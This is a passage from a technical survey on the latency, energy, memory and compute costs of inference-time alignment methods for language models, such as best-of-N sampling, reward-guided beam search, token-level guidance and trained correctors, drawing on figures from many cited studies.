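where ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy. The delay equals one job's time at 50% load and nine jobs' time at 90%. A GPU that batches requests doesn't follow this formula exactly, but delays also rise steeply as it approaches capacity. Best-of-N makes the queue worse in two ways, because it raises both the load and the time that each request ahead in the queue takes.

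When a batching server is busy, much of the added delay comes from slower generation rather than a longer wait for it to start. *Late but Valuable* (2026) reports that total output from Qwen3-8B on one GPU rose from 39 tokens per second with one active request to 938 with about 50, while the speed of each request fell from 39 to about 18. High load added 48 seconds to an answer with long reasoning, 40.1 of them during generation.

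A moderate number of extra sequences may hardly affect other users. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test with 40 short requests, run first alone and then alongside eight requests of 800 tokens each. The median slowdown was 2% to 7%, and the slowest 1% of short requests slowed by no more than 4%, whereas a common rule of thumb is that long requests make the slowest short ones take two to ten times as long. Continuous batching explains the result, since a long request advances one token at a time and doesn't block the others. Eight extra sequences are also far too few to fill a GPU, so the test is weak evidence about a server where hundreds of users each add fifteen candidates.

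Scoring can stall other users' responses just as a long prompt does, even at moderate load. If the reward model runs on the same GPU as the generator, a pass over 9,000 tokens stalls those responses for 0.29 seconds, or about 60 decode steps, unless the server splits the pass into smaller pieces.

### Waiting for the longest response

Best-of-N can't select a winner until the longest candidate is complete. The running example leaves out this delay because every response has exactly 500 tokens. Suppose instead that lengths are spread evenly between 250 and 750 tokens. The average is still 500, so the FLOPs barely change, but the longest of sixteen responses has about 720 tokens on average. With everything shared, the extra 220 decode steps increase the wait from 2.8 to about 3.9 seconds, or 1.6 times the wait for an average single response.

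Kim and colleagues describe the same effect in reinforcement learning, where a model generates large batches of responses as training material. As short responses finish, the batch shrinks, and the few remaining long ones leave most of the GPU's arithmetic units idle. The method in *EfficientRollout* turns on speculative decoding only when its roofline estimate predicts a benefit, which usually happens late in the batch. This reduced generation time by up to 24.2%.

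*Sample Count Is Not Enough* (Kashaniyan and Jannesari, 2026) measures a setting closer to best-of-N, a majority vote over up to eight generated answers to each grade-school mathematics problem. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on an A100, going from one answer to eight in a single batch raised the average time from 5.26 to 7.64 seconds, or 1.45 times. Waiting for the longest of the eight answers could explain the whole increase. If each decode step took equally long in both cases, that answer would need about 390 tokens, which is plausible given an average of about 266 and a cap of 512. Energy per query rose from 596 to 975 joules, far less than eightfold.

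### Eight answers in one call or in eight

In their main experiment, Kashaniyan and Jannesari kept the number of answers at eight and varied only how many they requested per call. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model on A100 GPUs, with 100 problems and three repetitions. The table shows energy use and 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of queries finish, relative to a single call.

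| Calls × answers per call | Energy, Phi-3-mini | Energy, Qwen | 95th-percentile latency, Phi-3-mini | 95th-percentile latency, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 × 4 | 1.63 | 1.66 | 1.81 | 1.97 |
| 4 × 2 | 2.71 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 3.57 |
| 8 × 1 | 4.64 | 4.86 | 5.77 | 6.12 |

Total token counts differed by no more than 1% between schedules. With Phi-3-mini, eight separate calls took 12.49 GPU-hours per 1,000 queries, compared with 2.09 for single calls. The GPU drew less power during the separate calls, 140 watts instead of 178, but ran for about six times as long.

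A simple step count predicts that eight separate calls take eight times as long as one batch of eight, because separate calls never share a weight read. The measured ratios averaged about 5.9 for Phi-3-mini and 5.5 for Qwen. They are probably below eight because the batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, a delay that separate calls avoid. Qwen's batch took 1.45 times as long as one answer, which gives a ratio of 8 / 1.45, or about 5.5.

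The penalty also appeared with multiple-choice science questions, where answers had only a few tokens. On an older GPU, the V100, eight calls took 2.9 times as long as one call with Phi-3-mini and 4.4 times as long with Qwen. Kashaniyan and Jannesari ran all of these tests with the Hugging Face library on otherwise idle GPUs. On a busy server with continuous batching, much less energy and GPU time should be wasted, but the user would still wait for all eight calls.

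Published studies rarely contain enough detail to tell these cases apart. Kashaniyan and Jannesari checked six earlier studies of multi-sample methods and found that all six reported the number of samples, but none reported the number of calls per query or the energy used.

### Letting N vary

The number of candidates can also depend on the prompt. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) divides a fixed sampling budget among a group of prompts. It draws a few responses to each prompt, estimates how the reward scores are distributed, and uses those estimates to give the remaining samples to the prompts where they are likely to raise the best score most.

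Raman and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adaptive allocation with two prompts, one where 95% of responses succeed and one where 5% do. Drawing 25 samples for each prompt solves an average of 1.72 prompts. Drawing ten for each and then giving the other 30 to a prompt that still has no success raises this to 1.87 with the same budget of 50 samples. In their experiments with real models, AdaBoN was competitive with an even split with a 20% larger budget.

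This approach needs a group of prompts so that it can shift samples from one to another. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, point out that with a single online prompt, AdaBoN gives that prompt the whole remaining budget. It then draws as many samples as best-of-N but in two rounds, which doubles the latency. The sample count follows from the algorithm, while the doubling holds on an idle GPU, where a batch of eight takes nearly as long as a batch of sixteen. On a full server, where time is proportional to batch size, two half-sized batches would take about as long as one large batch. Raman and colleagues designed AdaBoN for small groups of prompts on personal devices, and they limited it to two rounds because more would add latency.

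Jacobson and colleagues propose a method for single prompts that may stop after the first batch. It converts the best score so far into u, the probability that a new response would score lower. If u were known exactly, N more responses would raise it by an expected

N/(N + 1) − u + u<sup>N+1</sup>/(N + 1).

If the best response so far beats 90% of what the generator would write, generating 16 more responses raises that figure by 5.1 percentage points on average. The average gain falls to 0.6 points if the best response already beats 97%. The method draws a second batch when the expected gain outweighs the extra computation and waiting time.

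The method predicts the second batch's waiting time from the first's, because a busy server or a long prompt will probably slow both. It therefore needs no information about the server's load. If an operator counts each second of delay as a loss of one percentage point and ignores the compute used for generation, then at u = 90% a second batch of 16 is worthwhile when the first batch took 3 seconds, but not when it took 10.

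Jacobson and colleagues tested this in simulation, with stored reward scores and randomly generated latencies. The table shows the reduction from best-of-40, at equal reward, in a combined measure of latency and number of responses, where one second of latency counts as much as 100 responses.

| How latency depends on batch size | Saving without using the first batch's latency | Saving when using it |
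|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Partly | −0.1% | 2.6% |
| In full proportion | 9.9% | 28.2% |

The top row resembles an idle GPU, where drawing all the candidates at once is best if short waits are a priority. The bottom row resembles a full server, where a smaller batch finishes sooner and stopping early saves time. The simulation also assumed that latencies vary widely and that the first batch predicts the second one's latency as well as possible. Both assumptions favour the method, so a live server would probably show smaller savings.

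Load can affect energy as well as time. In *ATEST*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) measured up to 4.1 times as much energy for the same four samples when other work occupied the GPU. On grade-school mathematics, a query took 121.7 joules on an idle A100 and 455.6 on a heavily loaded one. The load came from a separate program that multiplied matrices, and the query's total included all the energy the GPU used while the query ran, so some of the increase came from the other program. When the load is other language-model requests in the same batch, energy per token can fall instead. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, generating eight answers together instead of one reduced the energy per token with Qwen from 2.22 to 0.46 joules.

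ATEST is a controller that starts with one sample and adds more in steps, up to eight. Before each step, it uses recent measurements to estimate how likely the new samples are to change the majority answer and how much energy they will take. On the mathematics problems, it averaged 2.09 samples per query on an idle GPU and exactly one under high load. It answered every query within the energy budget and got 60.0% right under high load. A version that chose the number of samples in advance from stored profiles refused 42.4% of those queries to save energy and got 44.0% right.

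Sampling in steps lengthened the critical path, with a 95th-percentile latency of 1.08 seconds on these problems, compared with 0.51 seconds for the version that generated all its samples at once. In a separate run with no competing work, choosing N in advance was also more accurate, at 68.6% against 63.2%.

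## The cost of beam search and token-by-token reward guidance

In the running example, beam search generates the same 8,000 tokens as best-of-16, but it stops the generator after every step to score partial responses. The search takes 12 times the FLOPs of one response if the reward model keeps its cache between rounds, and 142 times if it reprocesses every partial response from the start. Token-by-token guidance scores hundreds of times per response, so keeping the reward model's cache matters even more.

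### One round of beam search

Suppose the search builds a 500-token response in ten rounds of 50 tokens, with 16 branches in each round, and keeps four branches after each one. The table shows the resources the ninth round uses on an otherwise idle H100.

| Stage | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | 800 tokens, in 50 decode steps | 0.24 s |
| Score, if the reward model kept its cache | 800 new tokens | 0.03 s |
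| Score, if it didn't | 16 texts of 1,450 tokens | 0.74 s |
| Prune | Compare 16 scores and free the losers' caches | Almost none |
| Branch, with shared caches | Point new branches to their parents' cache blocks | Almost none |
| Branch, with copied caches | Copy up to 16 caches of 190 MB | Under 2 ms |

Copying caches therefore costs space rather than time. Scoring is the only stage where a software choice changes the time substantially, and the difference adds up over ten rounds:

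| What the reward model keeps between rounds | Tokens it processes | Total with the generator's 9,000 | Compared with one response | Time on an idle H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything it has read | 9,000 | 18,000 | 12 times | 2.8 s |
| The prompt only | 45,000 | 54,000 | 36 times | 3.9 s |
| Nothing | 204,000 | 213,000 | 142 times | 9.0 s |

With everything kept, beam search takes as many FLOPs as best-of-16 with full sharing, and about the same time. On a full server, the method in the top row takes about 8.5 times the GPU time of a single response, and the one in the bottom row takes about 94 times. A smaller reward model, with 1 billion parameters, reduces the penalty for rereading and lowers the bottom row's figure from 142 times a single response to 23 times.

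A reward model that stores nothing between rounds must reprocess earlier tokens in each new round. Over R rounds, it processes 16 × (1,000R + 250(R + 1)) tokens. That is 24,000 tokens for one round (the same as best-of-16), 64,000 for three and 204,000 for ten.

Beam search needs less memory than best-of-16 because it deletes most branches early. In the last round, the generator's cache holds the prompt, up to four separate histories of 450 tokens each, and 16 new steps of 50 tokens each. That is at most 1,000 + 1,800 + 800 = 3,600 tokens, or 450 MiB, compared with 1,125 MiB for best-of-16. If the survivors all descend from one early branch, the cache can be as small as 300 MiB. A reward model that keeps its cache needs the same amount again.

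The user can also see text earlier if the search keeps only one branch per round, because each step is final once the reward model has chosen it. With 16 candidates per step, the first 50 tokens would appear after about a third of a second, while best-of-16 shows nothing for about three seconds. A search that keeps four branches can show only the text that all four share.

### Waiting for the slowest branch

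These timings are for steps of exactly 50 tokens. In practice, a step often ends at a line break, so some branches finish long before others. The search can't select the best four until the slowest branch has finished.

If step lengths are spread evenly between 25 and 75 tokens and are independent of the scores, the longest of 16 steps has 72 tokens on average, so ten rounds take about 720 decode steps instead of 500. Best-of-16 with the same variation takes only about 580, because long and short steps partly cancel out within each response. Beam search loses this advantage because it waits for the longest step in every round, which adds about 1.1 seconds to the search. Using a fixed number of tokens per step would avoid most of the wait, but steps could then end in the middle of a sentence.

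*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (Jeong, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured the wait on an A100 that handled one mathematics problem at a time. With a 3-billion-parameter generator and four or eight branches, waiting took a median of about 20% to 55% of the running time, and more on harder problems. In the example above, a branch of average length would wait for about 31% of the decode time.

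In another test, with a 7-billion-parameter generator, a reward model of the same size and many requests at once, generation took about 2.3 times as long as scoring. About 7% of the time went to other work, which a FLOP count does not include. Tokenisation, the conversion of text into tokens, made up roughly 40% of this other work, because the software must rebuild the input in the reward model's own format at every scoring step.

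### Fewer rounds in TreeBoN

Longer steps between scores reduce both the waiting and the rereading. *TreeBoN* (Qiu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) described an early method of this kind, which scores partial responses after large segments, such as a third of the full length. It discards the low-scoring ones and generates several continuations of each of the others. Using what the paper describes as the same amount of computation as best-of-N, TreeBoN's answers won about 60% to 65% of comparisons on several sets of general and tutoring prompts.

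Beam search with 8 branches needs about the same generation FLOPs as sampling 8 complete responses, because it generates as many tokens in total. If the search keeps two branches after the first segment and samples four continuations of each, the next segment also has 8 branches.

This count leaves out the time finished branches spend waiting for the slowest one after each segment. It also leaves out differences in scoring. TreeBoN takes its scores from a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score depends on how much more likely the DPO model is to write the text than a reference model is. If neither is the generator, two extra models must process every branch. With models of the running example's size and full caching, the total would be 27,000 tokens, or 18 times one response instead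 of 12. If the generator is the reference model, its probabilities are already available and the total stays at 12 times one response.

Qiu and colleagues also note that branches can share their parents' caches, which would make the tree more efficient than their comparison assumes.

TreeBoN still won 55% of comparisons with 6.3% of best-of-N's compute. That reduction would free most of the GPU time on a full server, but waiting time on an idle GPU would fall by much less than compute.

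Qiu and colleagues chose DPO scores because ordinary reward models scored unfinished answers unreliably. When an answer was a third complete, its score correlated little with the score of the full answer. With such a model, each extra scoring round increases the risk that the search discards the best answer.

### Same FLOPs, different running times

Two searches can generate the same number of tokens but need very different amounts of cache. In the running example, a search that keeps 16 separate histories to the end stores 9,000 tokens, while one whose branches share most of their history stores 2,400. *ETS* (Hooper, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed that this difference clearly affects running time at larger scale.

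They compared three methods with 256 branches:

- Beam search kept the 16 highest-scoring branches at each step.
- DVTS (diverse verifier tree search) divided the branches among 16 separate subtrees and searched within each one.
- REBASE gave higher-scoring branches more continuations, but also continued some weaker ones.

REBASE allocates continuations in proportion to exp(R/T), where R is a branch's score and T controls how evenly it spreads them. At T = 0.2, the value used in the experiments, a branch with a score of 0.9 gets about 2.7 times as many continuations as one with 0.7. This made REBASE the most accurate of the three by keeping its search more varied than ordinary beam search, which tended to collapse onto a few similar lines of reasoning.

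The generator and reward model had 34 billion parameters each and ran on separate H100 NVL GPUs, with eight problems in progress at once. All three methods had similar FLOPs and numbers of model calls, but REBASE took much longer because its varied branches shared less of their cache. Hooper and colleagues give three reasons why a larger cache slows the search:

- Each decode step has more cache to read, if the software reads shared parts only once.
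- If the caches don't fit in memory together, the GPU must process the branches in several groups and read the weights again for each group.
- The software may have to delete and recompute earlier parts of the tree.

Their FLOP estimate counts only generated tokens, so it misses this recomputation.

Memory was probably tight in this test. At 16 bits per weight, the generator takes up 68 GB of the GPU's 94 GB. The remaining 26 GB would have to hold the caches for up to 2,048 branches, which leaves about 13 MB per branch, enough to cache 65 tokens of unshared text. The search can work at this width only if branches share most of their cache or are processed in turn.

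### How ETS chooses branches

ETS (efficient tree search) starts from REBASE but prefers sets of branches with more shared history. It can't assign a fixed cost to each branch, because a branch adds little cache if the search is keeping its siblings anyway. It therefore evaluates whole sets, and chooses the set S that maximises

(share of REBASE weight kept) − λ<sub>b</sub> × (share of tree nodes kept) + λ<sub>d</sub> × (share of clusters kept).

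A node is one step in the tree, so the second term penalises cache that only a few branches use. For the third term, a small language model converts the latest step of each branch into a vector, and the software clusters branches with similar vectors. Without this term, the search might delete the only branch with a different idea and keep several that repeat the same idea in different words. A standard optimisation program solves the problem at every step.

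The table shows, in order, accuracy with REBASE, accuracy with ETS, and the reduction in cache size. MATH500 contains competition problems and GSM8K grade-school problems.

| Generator and test | 16 branches | 64 branches | 256 branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-34B, MATH500 | 47.2% → 47.0%, 1.2× | 50.8% → 51.2%, 1.5× | 52.0% → 52.8%, 1.8× |
| Mistral-7B, MATH500 | 38.8% → 39.4%, 1.3× | 43.4% → 43.2%, 1.3× | 42.4% → 42.2%, 1.7× |
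| Llemma-34B, GSM8K | 87.7% → 87.5%, 1.5× | 89.0% → 89.3%, 1.7× | 89.3% → 89.3%, 1.8× |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 88.6% → 88.3%, 1.2× | 89.1% → 89.2%, 1.6× | 90.1% → 89.6%, 1.3× |

The largest loss of accuracy is 0.5 percentage points. Losses are small partly because Hooper and colleagues tried several values of λ<sub>b</sub> and aimed for the strongest compression that reduced accuracy by no more than 0.2%. A user with a new task would have to find a suitable value first.

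With Llemma-34B and 256 branches on 100 MATH500 problems, ETS completed 1.4 times as much work per second as REBASE, each at its best number of simultaneous problems. The gain is smaller than the 1.8-fold reduction in cache, probably because reading the weights and scoring the steps still take time. The cluster term made a modest difference to the cache reduction. Without it, the reduction at 256 branches was 1.7-fold with the same accuracy. At 16 branches, the reduction was slightly larger without the term than with it.

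ETS would barely speed up the running example, because even 16 separate histories take up only 1.2 GB, while the GPU reads 16 GB of weights at every decode step.

### A reward at every token

ARGS, the token-by-token method described earlier, uses the reward model to score the k most likely next tokens at each step. With k = 10, a 500-token response needs 5,000 scores. The table gives the estimated cost for three kinds of scorer. The last is a small network, assumed here to have 100 million parameters, that takes the generator's internal state as input.

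| Scorer | Tokens the reward model processes | FLOPs compared with one response | Time on an idle H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model that rereads the text | 6.25 million | About 4,200 times | About 200 s |
| The same model with a cache | 6,000 | 5 times | 4.9 s |
| Small network on the generator's state | None | 1.01 times | 2.5 s |

With a cache, token-by-token guidance takes fewer FLOPs than best-of-16 but more time. It takes 5 times the FLOPs and twice the time of generating one response, while best-of-16 with full sharing takes 12 times the FLOPs and 1.15 times the time. After every token, the GPU has to read the reward model's 16 GB of weights to score only ten candidates, so it moves twice as much data as it would running the generator alone.

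In *SyRuP*, Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) timed several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B. SyRuP aims to make a model follow its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, by adding two signals to the generator's scores for the top ten tokens. One comes from a small reward network that uses the generator's internal states. The other, a contrast signal, measures how much the system prompt changes the generator's preference for a token compared with a neutral prompt. GenARM uses a separate reward model trained to guide individual tokens. The ratings in the table are GPT-4o mini's scores for the responses, from 1 to 5.

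| Method | Time per token | Compared with no guidance | Peak memory | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 24.4 ms | 1.00 | 2.9 GB | 3.25 |
| Reward network only | 25.5 ms | 1.04 | 3.1 GB | 3.43 |
| Contrast signal only | 49.1 ms | 2.02 | 3.0 GB | 3.68 |
| SyRuP (both) | 53.0 ms | 2.18 | 3.1 GB | 3.95 |
| GenARM | 68.2 ms | 2.80 | 6.4 GB | 3.74 |
| ARGS | 125.0 ms | 5.13 | 10.2 GB | 3.19 |

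ARGS took five times as long as decoding without guidance and got a slightly lower rating. DeAL, which looks ahead by generating possible continuations, took 16.83 times as long. The reward network added only 4% to the time, so scoring at every token doesn't have to be slow.

Most of SyRuP's extra time comes from the contrast signal, which needs a second pass through the generator. The time almost exactly doubled, which suggests the software ran the two passes one after the other. Both passes use the same weights, so running them as a batch of two should remove most of the delay on an otherwise idle GPU. The 24.4 milliseconds measured here also point to large software overheads, since an H100 can read the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in less than a millisecond. The ratios could therefore change with larger models or faster software.

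ARGS is also slow with larger models. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where the generator and reward model have about 8 billion parameters each, ARGS took an average of 14.05 seconds per prompt. If the responses averaged 128 tokens, the length the paper uses to illustrate another cost, ARGS took about 110 milliseconds per token, compared with about 10 milliseconds in the cached estimate for the running example. The paper's method changes the reward scores before ARGS uses them, which adds only 0.03 seconds to a 128-token response.

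### Carrying the generator's cache forward

The generator can waste as much computation as the reward model if the software sends it the whole text again at each step. In the running example, beam search would take 272 times the FLOPs of one response if neither model kept a cache and every branch ran separately.

*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* compares generation with and without carrying the cache forward, using a 7-billion-parameter generator that writes five candidates per step and keeps one. Carrying the cache forward cut the time from 165.40 to 39.08 seconds with a reward model, a factor of 4.2, and from 47.62 to 9.72 seconds for sampling without one.

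Rereading the text once per step can't explain a saving this large. An H100 needs about 30 milliseconds to process 1,000 tokens with a model of this size, so it could make more than a thousand such passes in 38 seconds. The slower version probably reread the text at every token or had other large overheads. A system that already uses a cache within each step should gain much less.

Even with the cache, guided decoding took four times as long as unguided sampling. Five candidates in one batch should take only slightly longer to generate than one, so much of the difference probably comes from scoring or from candidates that weren't batched.

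### Using the waiting time

Several recent systems let branches that finish a step early continue instead of waiting for the slowest one. *Democratizing Agentic AI with Fast Test-Time Scaling on the Edge* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FlashTTS, which was built for consumer GPUs with 24 GB of memory. When a branch finishes its step early, FlashTTS starts generating the next step before the reward model has scored the current one. It favours branches that scored well in the previous round, because scores in consecutive rounds tend to be similar. If the branch survives, part of its next step is already written; otherwise, FlashTTS discards the extra tokens. The reward model scores the current step without these tokens, so they don't affect which branches survive.

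FlashTTS also divides memory unevenly between the two models. The reward model reached 80% of its top speed with less than 1 GB of cache, while the generator needed five to ten times as much. FlashTTS schedules branches with a common history together, so it deletes and recomputes less of their cache. Compared with vLLM, these changes reduced latency by 38% to 68% and raised useful output per second by an average of 2.2 times.

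Working ahead can slow beam search on a busy server, because the extra tokens take up capacity that other users' requests need. In Jeong and colleagues' tests with four branches per request, a simple version of the idea raised the average number of active branches from about three to six. It also made two to three times as many calls to the reward model, because it scored each branch separately. It was faster than ordinary beam search when the server handled few requests at once, but slower when it handled more than eight.

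The SpecScale system limits the waste in three ways. It stops a branch as soon as enough others have scored higher. While branches still have identical text, it runs the generator once and draws all their next tokens from the same probabilities. Between 25% and 50% of the generated tokens were common to several branches, so this also reduces the FLOPs of an ordinary beam search. Finally, it collects scoring work from different requests and usually processes it in batches of about 2,048 tokens.

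With eight branches on competition mathematics, SpecScale produced 1.51 times as many tokens per second as ordinary beam search with a 3-billion-parameter generator, and 1.43 times as many with a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy with the smaller generator changed by −0.6 to +1.4 percentage points across three test sets and two search widths. With the larger generator and four branches, SpecScale served about 1.6 requests per second, compared with about 0.8 for FlashTTS at the same latency. For that comparison, the researchers used their own version of FlashTTS, which left out two features meant for GPUs with little memory.

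Part of SpecScale's gain comes from ending a round early when enough branches have received a perfect score of 1.0 from the reward model. This happened often with the Qwen models and less often with the Llama models. Many reward models for helpfulness or safety have no maximum score, so this shortcut wouldn't work with them.

### Letting a small model write the drafts

A small model can also generate whole candidate steps for the large model to check, much as in speculative decoding. If a 1-billion-parameter model generated every step in the running example, and the 8-billion-parameter generator and the reward model both processed them, the search would take about 0.9 seconds instead of 2.8. The total FLOPs would rise from 12 to 12.75 times those of one response, because the large model would still process every token and the small model would add its own computation.

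Measured savings are much smaller. *SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) reduced latency by up to about 18% compared with beam search (up to 15.3% in an earlier workshop version), with similar or better accuracy on mathematics and science questions. It starts with the large model and switches to the small one once a partial answer has a high enough reward. In a test where the large model wrote the first eight steps, the small model finished high-scoring answers almost as successfully as the large one, but solved almost none of the problems with low-scoring beginnings. The saving is limited because the large model still has to write the difficult parts.

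The method in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) has the small model draft each step instead. It scores each draft by combining the reward with how likely the large model would be to write the same step. If the chosen draft scores below a threshold, the large model writes a new set of candidates. The table compares the method with stepwise sampling from the large model alone. The times per problem are the reported seconds per step multiplied by the number of steps.

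| Small and large model | Candidates per step | Drafts accepted | Large model alone | With drafts | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B, on H100s | 4 | 76.7% | 5.8 s | 4.6 s | 22% |
| The same | 16 | 82.0% | 9.9 s | 8.2 s | 17% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and 14B, on A100s | 4 | 88.0% | 20.7 s | 15.0 s | 28% |
| The same | 16 | 91.5% | 45.1 s | 33.3 s | 26% |

The method saves only about a quarter of the time, even when it accepts nine drafts in ten. The 7-billion-parameter reward model must score the candidates either way, and Geuter and colleagues expect a smaller one to save more time. Each rejected draft also delays the large model's start. Each of the three models had its own GPU, so the shorter wait doesn't necessarily mean less GPU time. With Qwen3 and 16 candidates, the drafts also reduced accuracy by about 3% in relative terms.

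### When the cache doesn't fit on the GPU

On a small GPU, the software may have to keep part of the cache in the computer's main memory and transfer it when needed. These transfers are much slower than reads from the GPU's own memory and can take up most of the search time. *Locality-Aware Beam Scheduling for Efficient Test-Time Compute with a Consumer-grade GPU* reduces them by grouping branches with shared histories and reusing cache data already on the GPU. Its method also loads the next group's data while the GPU processes the current one.

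This cut cache transfers by more than 95% and made the search 3.4 to 9.7 times as fast on OPT-6.7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-7B. The baseline was a system that moves the cache one layer at a time, so the speedup applies only when the cache is too large for the GPU. These models need about 0.52 MB of cache per token, four times as much as the running example. A model with a smaller cache per token could run a wider search before it needed any transfers.

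## The cost of correction pipelines

A correction pipeline starts from a finished draft, so its work adds directly to the wait, unlike beam search, which steers a response while the generator is writing it. In the running example, an 8-billion-parameter corrector takes 2.3 times the FLOPs of one response and twice the time. It needs far fewer FLOPs than best-of-16 but takes longer.

Correction takes three main forms. A trained corrector rewrites another model's draft. In self-critique, the generator comments on its own draft and then revises it. Partial resampling keeps the beginning of a draft, has the generator write a new ending, and uses a reward model's score to decide whether to keep that ending.

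| | Trained corrector | Self-critique and revision | Partial resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to read again | Prompt and draft | None, if the same conversation continues | None before the new ending |
| Reusable caches | None from the generator | The whole conversation | Everything before the new ending, in both models |
| Weights in memory | 32 GB | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| What must finish first | The whole draft | The draft, then the critique | The previous ending and its score |

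### A trained corrector

Like the reward model, the corrector can't use the generator's cache, so it processes the prompt and the draft from the start.

| Stage | Tokens | Time on an idle H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator reads the prompt | 1,000 | 0.03 s |
| Generator writes the draft | 500 | 2.41 s |
| Corrector reads the prompt and draft | 1,500 | 0.05 s |
| Corrector writes the new version | 500 | 2.42 s |
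| Total | 3,500 | 4.9 s |

The user sees nothing for about 2.5 seconds, and then the corrected version can stream normally. On a full server, the request takes about 171 milliseconds of GPU time instead of 73, or about 2.3 times as much, which is close to the ratio of FLOPs.

These figures change with the size of the corrector, the length of the draft and the number of rounds:

| Variation | FLOPs compared with one response | Total time | First token |
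|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter corrector | 2.3 times | 4.9 s | 2.5 s |
| 2-billion-parameter corrector | 1.3 times | 3.1 s | 2.5 s |
| 8 billion, draft and correction of 2,000 tokens each | 2.7 times | 19.7 s | 9.8 s |
| 8 billion, three rounds of correction | 5 times | 9.9 s | 7.4 s |

A smaller corrector shortens the correction step but hardly affects the time to first token, which depends on the draft. Longer drafts push the FLOP ratio towards 3, because the pipeline generates the draft, processes it as input and generates a corrected version, while the prompt accounts for a smaller share of the compute.

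Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Aligner needs extra resources at inference and suggest exploring correctors as small as 0.5 billion parameters, which would add only 8% to the FLOPs in the running example. Their results already support using small correctors. They measured harmlessness by the percentage of comparisons that the corrected answer won against the draft, minus the percentage it lost. Averaged over 11 generators and two sets of safety prompts, this margin was 21.6 points with a 2-billion-parameter corrector, 23.8 with 7 billion and 26.0 with 13 billion. Some of those generators were also much larger than the corrector. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, a 7-billion-parameter corrector would add about 13% to the FLOPs at the running example's lengths.

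### Correcting only some drafts

Many drafts need no correction, so a developer could add a gate that passes good ones straight to the user. Suppose the gate is the 8-billion-parameter reward model and sends 20% of drafts to the corrector. The average request then takes 1,500 tokens for the draft, 1,500 for the gate and 400 for correction. The total is 3,400 tokens, compared with 3,500 for correcting every draft. This gate saves FLOPs only if it sends fewer than 25% of drafts to the corrector.

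Scoring saves much more time than computation because it is a short prefill pass. The average wait falls from 4.9 to 3.0 seconds, although one request in five still takes about 5 seconds. A small classifier that used the generator's internal state would save both time and computation, with an average of about 1,900 tokens.

The corrector itself might also serve as the gate. Ji and colleagues examined its internal activity and found that its early layers determine how much of the draft to change, while later layers carry out the change. If a classifier could detect this amount while the corrector reads the draft, the software could skip rewriting drafts that need no change. The average would then be 3,100 tokens, because the corrector would still read every draft.

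### Correcting one sentence at a time

*Stream Aligner* shortens the initial wait by correcting each sentence before the generator writes the next. With ten sentences of 50 tokens, the first corrected text in the running example would appear after about 0.3 seconds instead of 2.5. The measured difference was similar, with Aligner's first-token latency ten times that of Stream Aligner.

The total time stays at about 5 seconds, since the two models still generate 1,000 tokens in sequence. The FLOPs rise to about 2.9 times those of one response, even with good caching. After each correction, the generator has to process the new sentence, and the corrector has to process it again because its cached version followed a draft sentence that has since been removed.

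*Stream Aligner* also reports an inference time per token 0.80 times Aligner's, and attributes this to the corrector writing more of the text than the larger, slower generator. The running example wouldn't gain this way because its models are the same size. A smaller corrector saves time, at some loss of quality. On mathematics problems with Llama 3 8B as the generator, an 8-billion-parameter corrector raised accuracy by 11.3 points, while a 2-billion-parameter one raised it by 6.1 points in nearly half the time.

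Correcting more sentences doesn't always help. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the helpfulness margin peaked at 76.1 points after a few corrections and fell to 9.9 by the last round reported. The paper's explanation is that the answers became too wordy.

### Copying the draft instead of writing it again

A corrector that changes only a few words of a draft still generates every token of the new version, one decode step at a time. Speculative decoding can avoid most of these steps by using the draft as the proposed text. The corrector checks several draft tokens in one pass, accepts them up to the first one it would change, and writes its own token there.

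*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), a study of code repair, gives a formula for the benefit. If a share D of the text changes and the software proposes K tokens at a time, the number of tokens per pass is proportional to

(1 − (1 − D)<sup>K+1</sup>) / D.

With K = 10 and D = 10%, this comes to 6.9 tokens per pass, so the corrector needs 73 passes instead of 500.

| Share of the draft that changes | Corrector's passes | Total time, idle | FLOPs compared with one response | GPU time for the correction, full server |
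|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, without copying | 500 | 4.9 s | 2.3 times | 98 ms |
| 10% | 73 | 2.8 s | 2.5 times | 79 ms |
| 20% | 109 | 3.0 s | 2.8 times | 94 ms |
| 50% | 250 | 3.7 s | 3.8 times | 153 ms |

On an idle GPU, copying saves time in every row, because checking eleven tokens takes no longer than generating one. Copying also increases FLOPs, because the corrector processes even the tokens it rejects. On a full server, copying therefore helps with light edits but wastes capacity with heavy ones. The formula assumes that changes fall at random, but real edits often cluster, which leaves longer stretches to copy.

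In *CopySpec*, Dumitru, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the speedup from reusing text when models revise their own earlier answers. When the last three tokens also appear earlier in the context, CopySpec proposes the ten tokens that followed them there. With Qwen2.5-72B and one request at a time, requests to vary a previous answer ran 2.04 times as fast on average, ranging from 1.2 times for humanities questions to 3.08 times for role-play. On the third turn of a self-correction task in grade-school mathematics, the speedup was 2.66 times. The output was identical to that of ordinary decoding, because the model accepts only the tokens it would have chosen without CopySpec.

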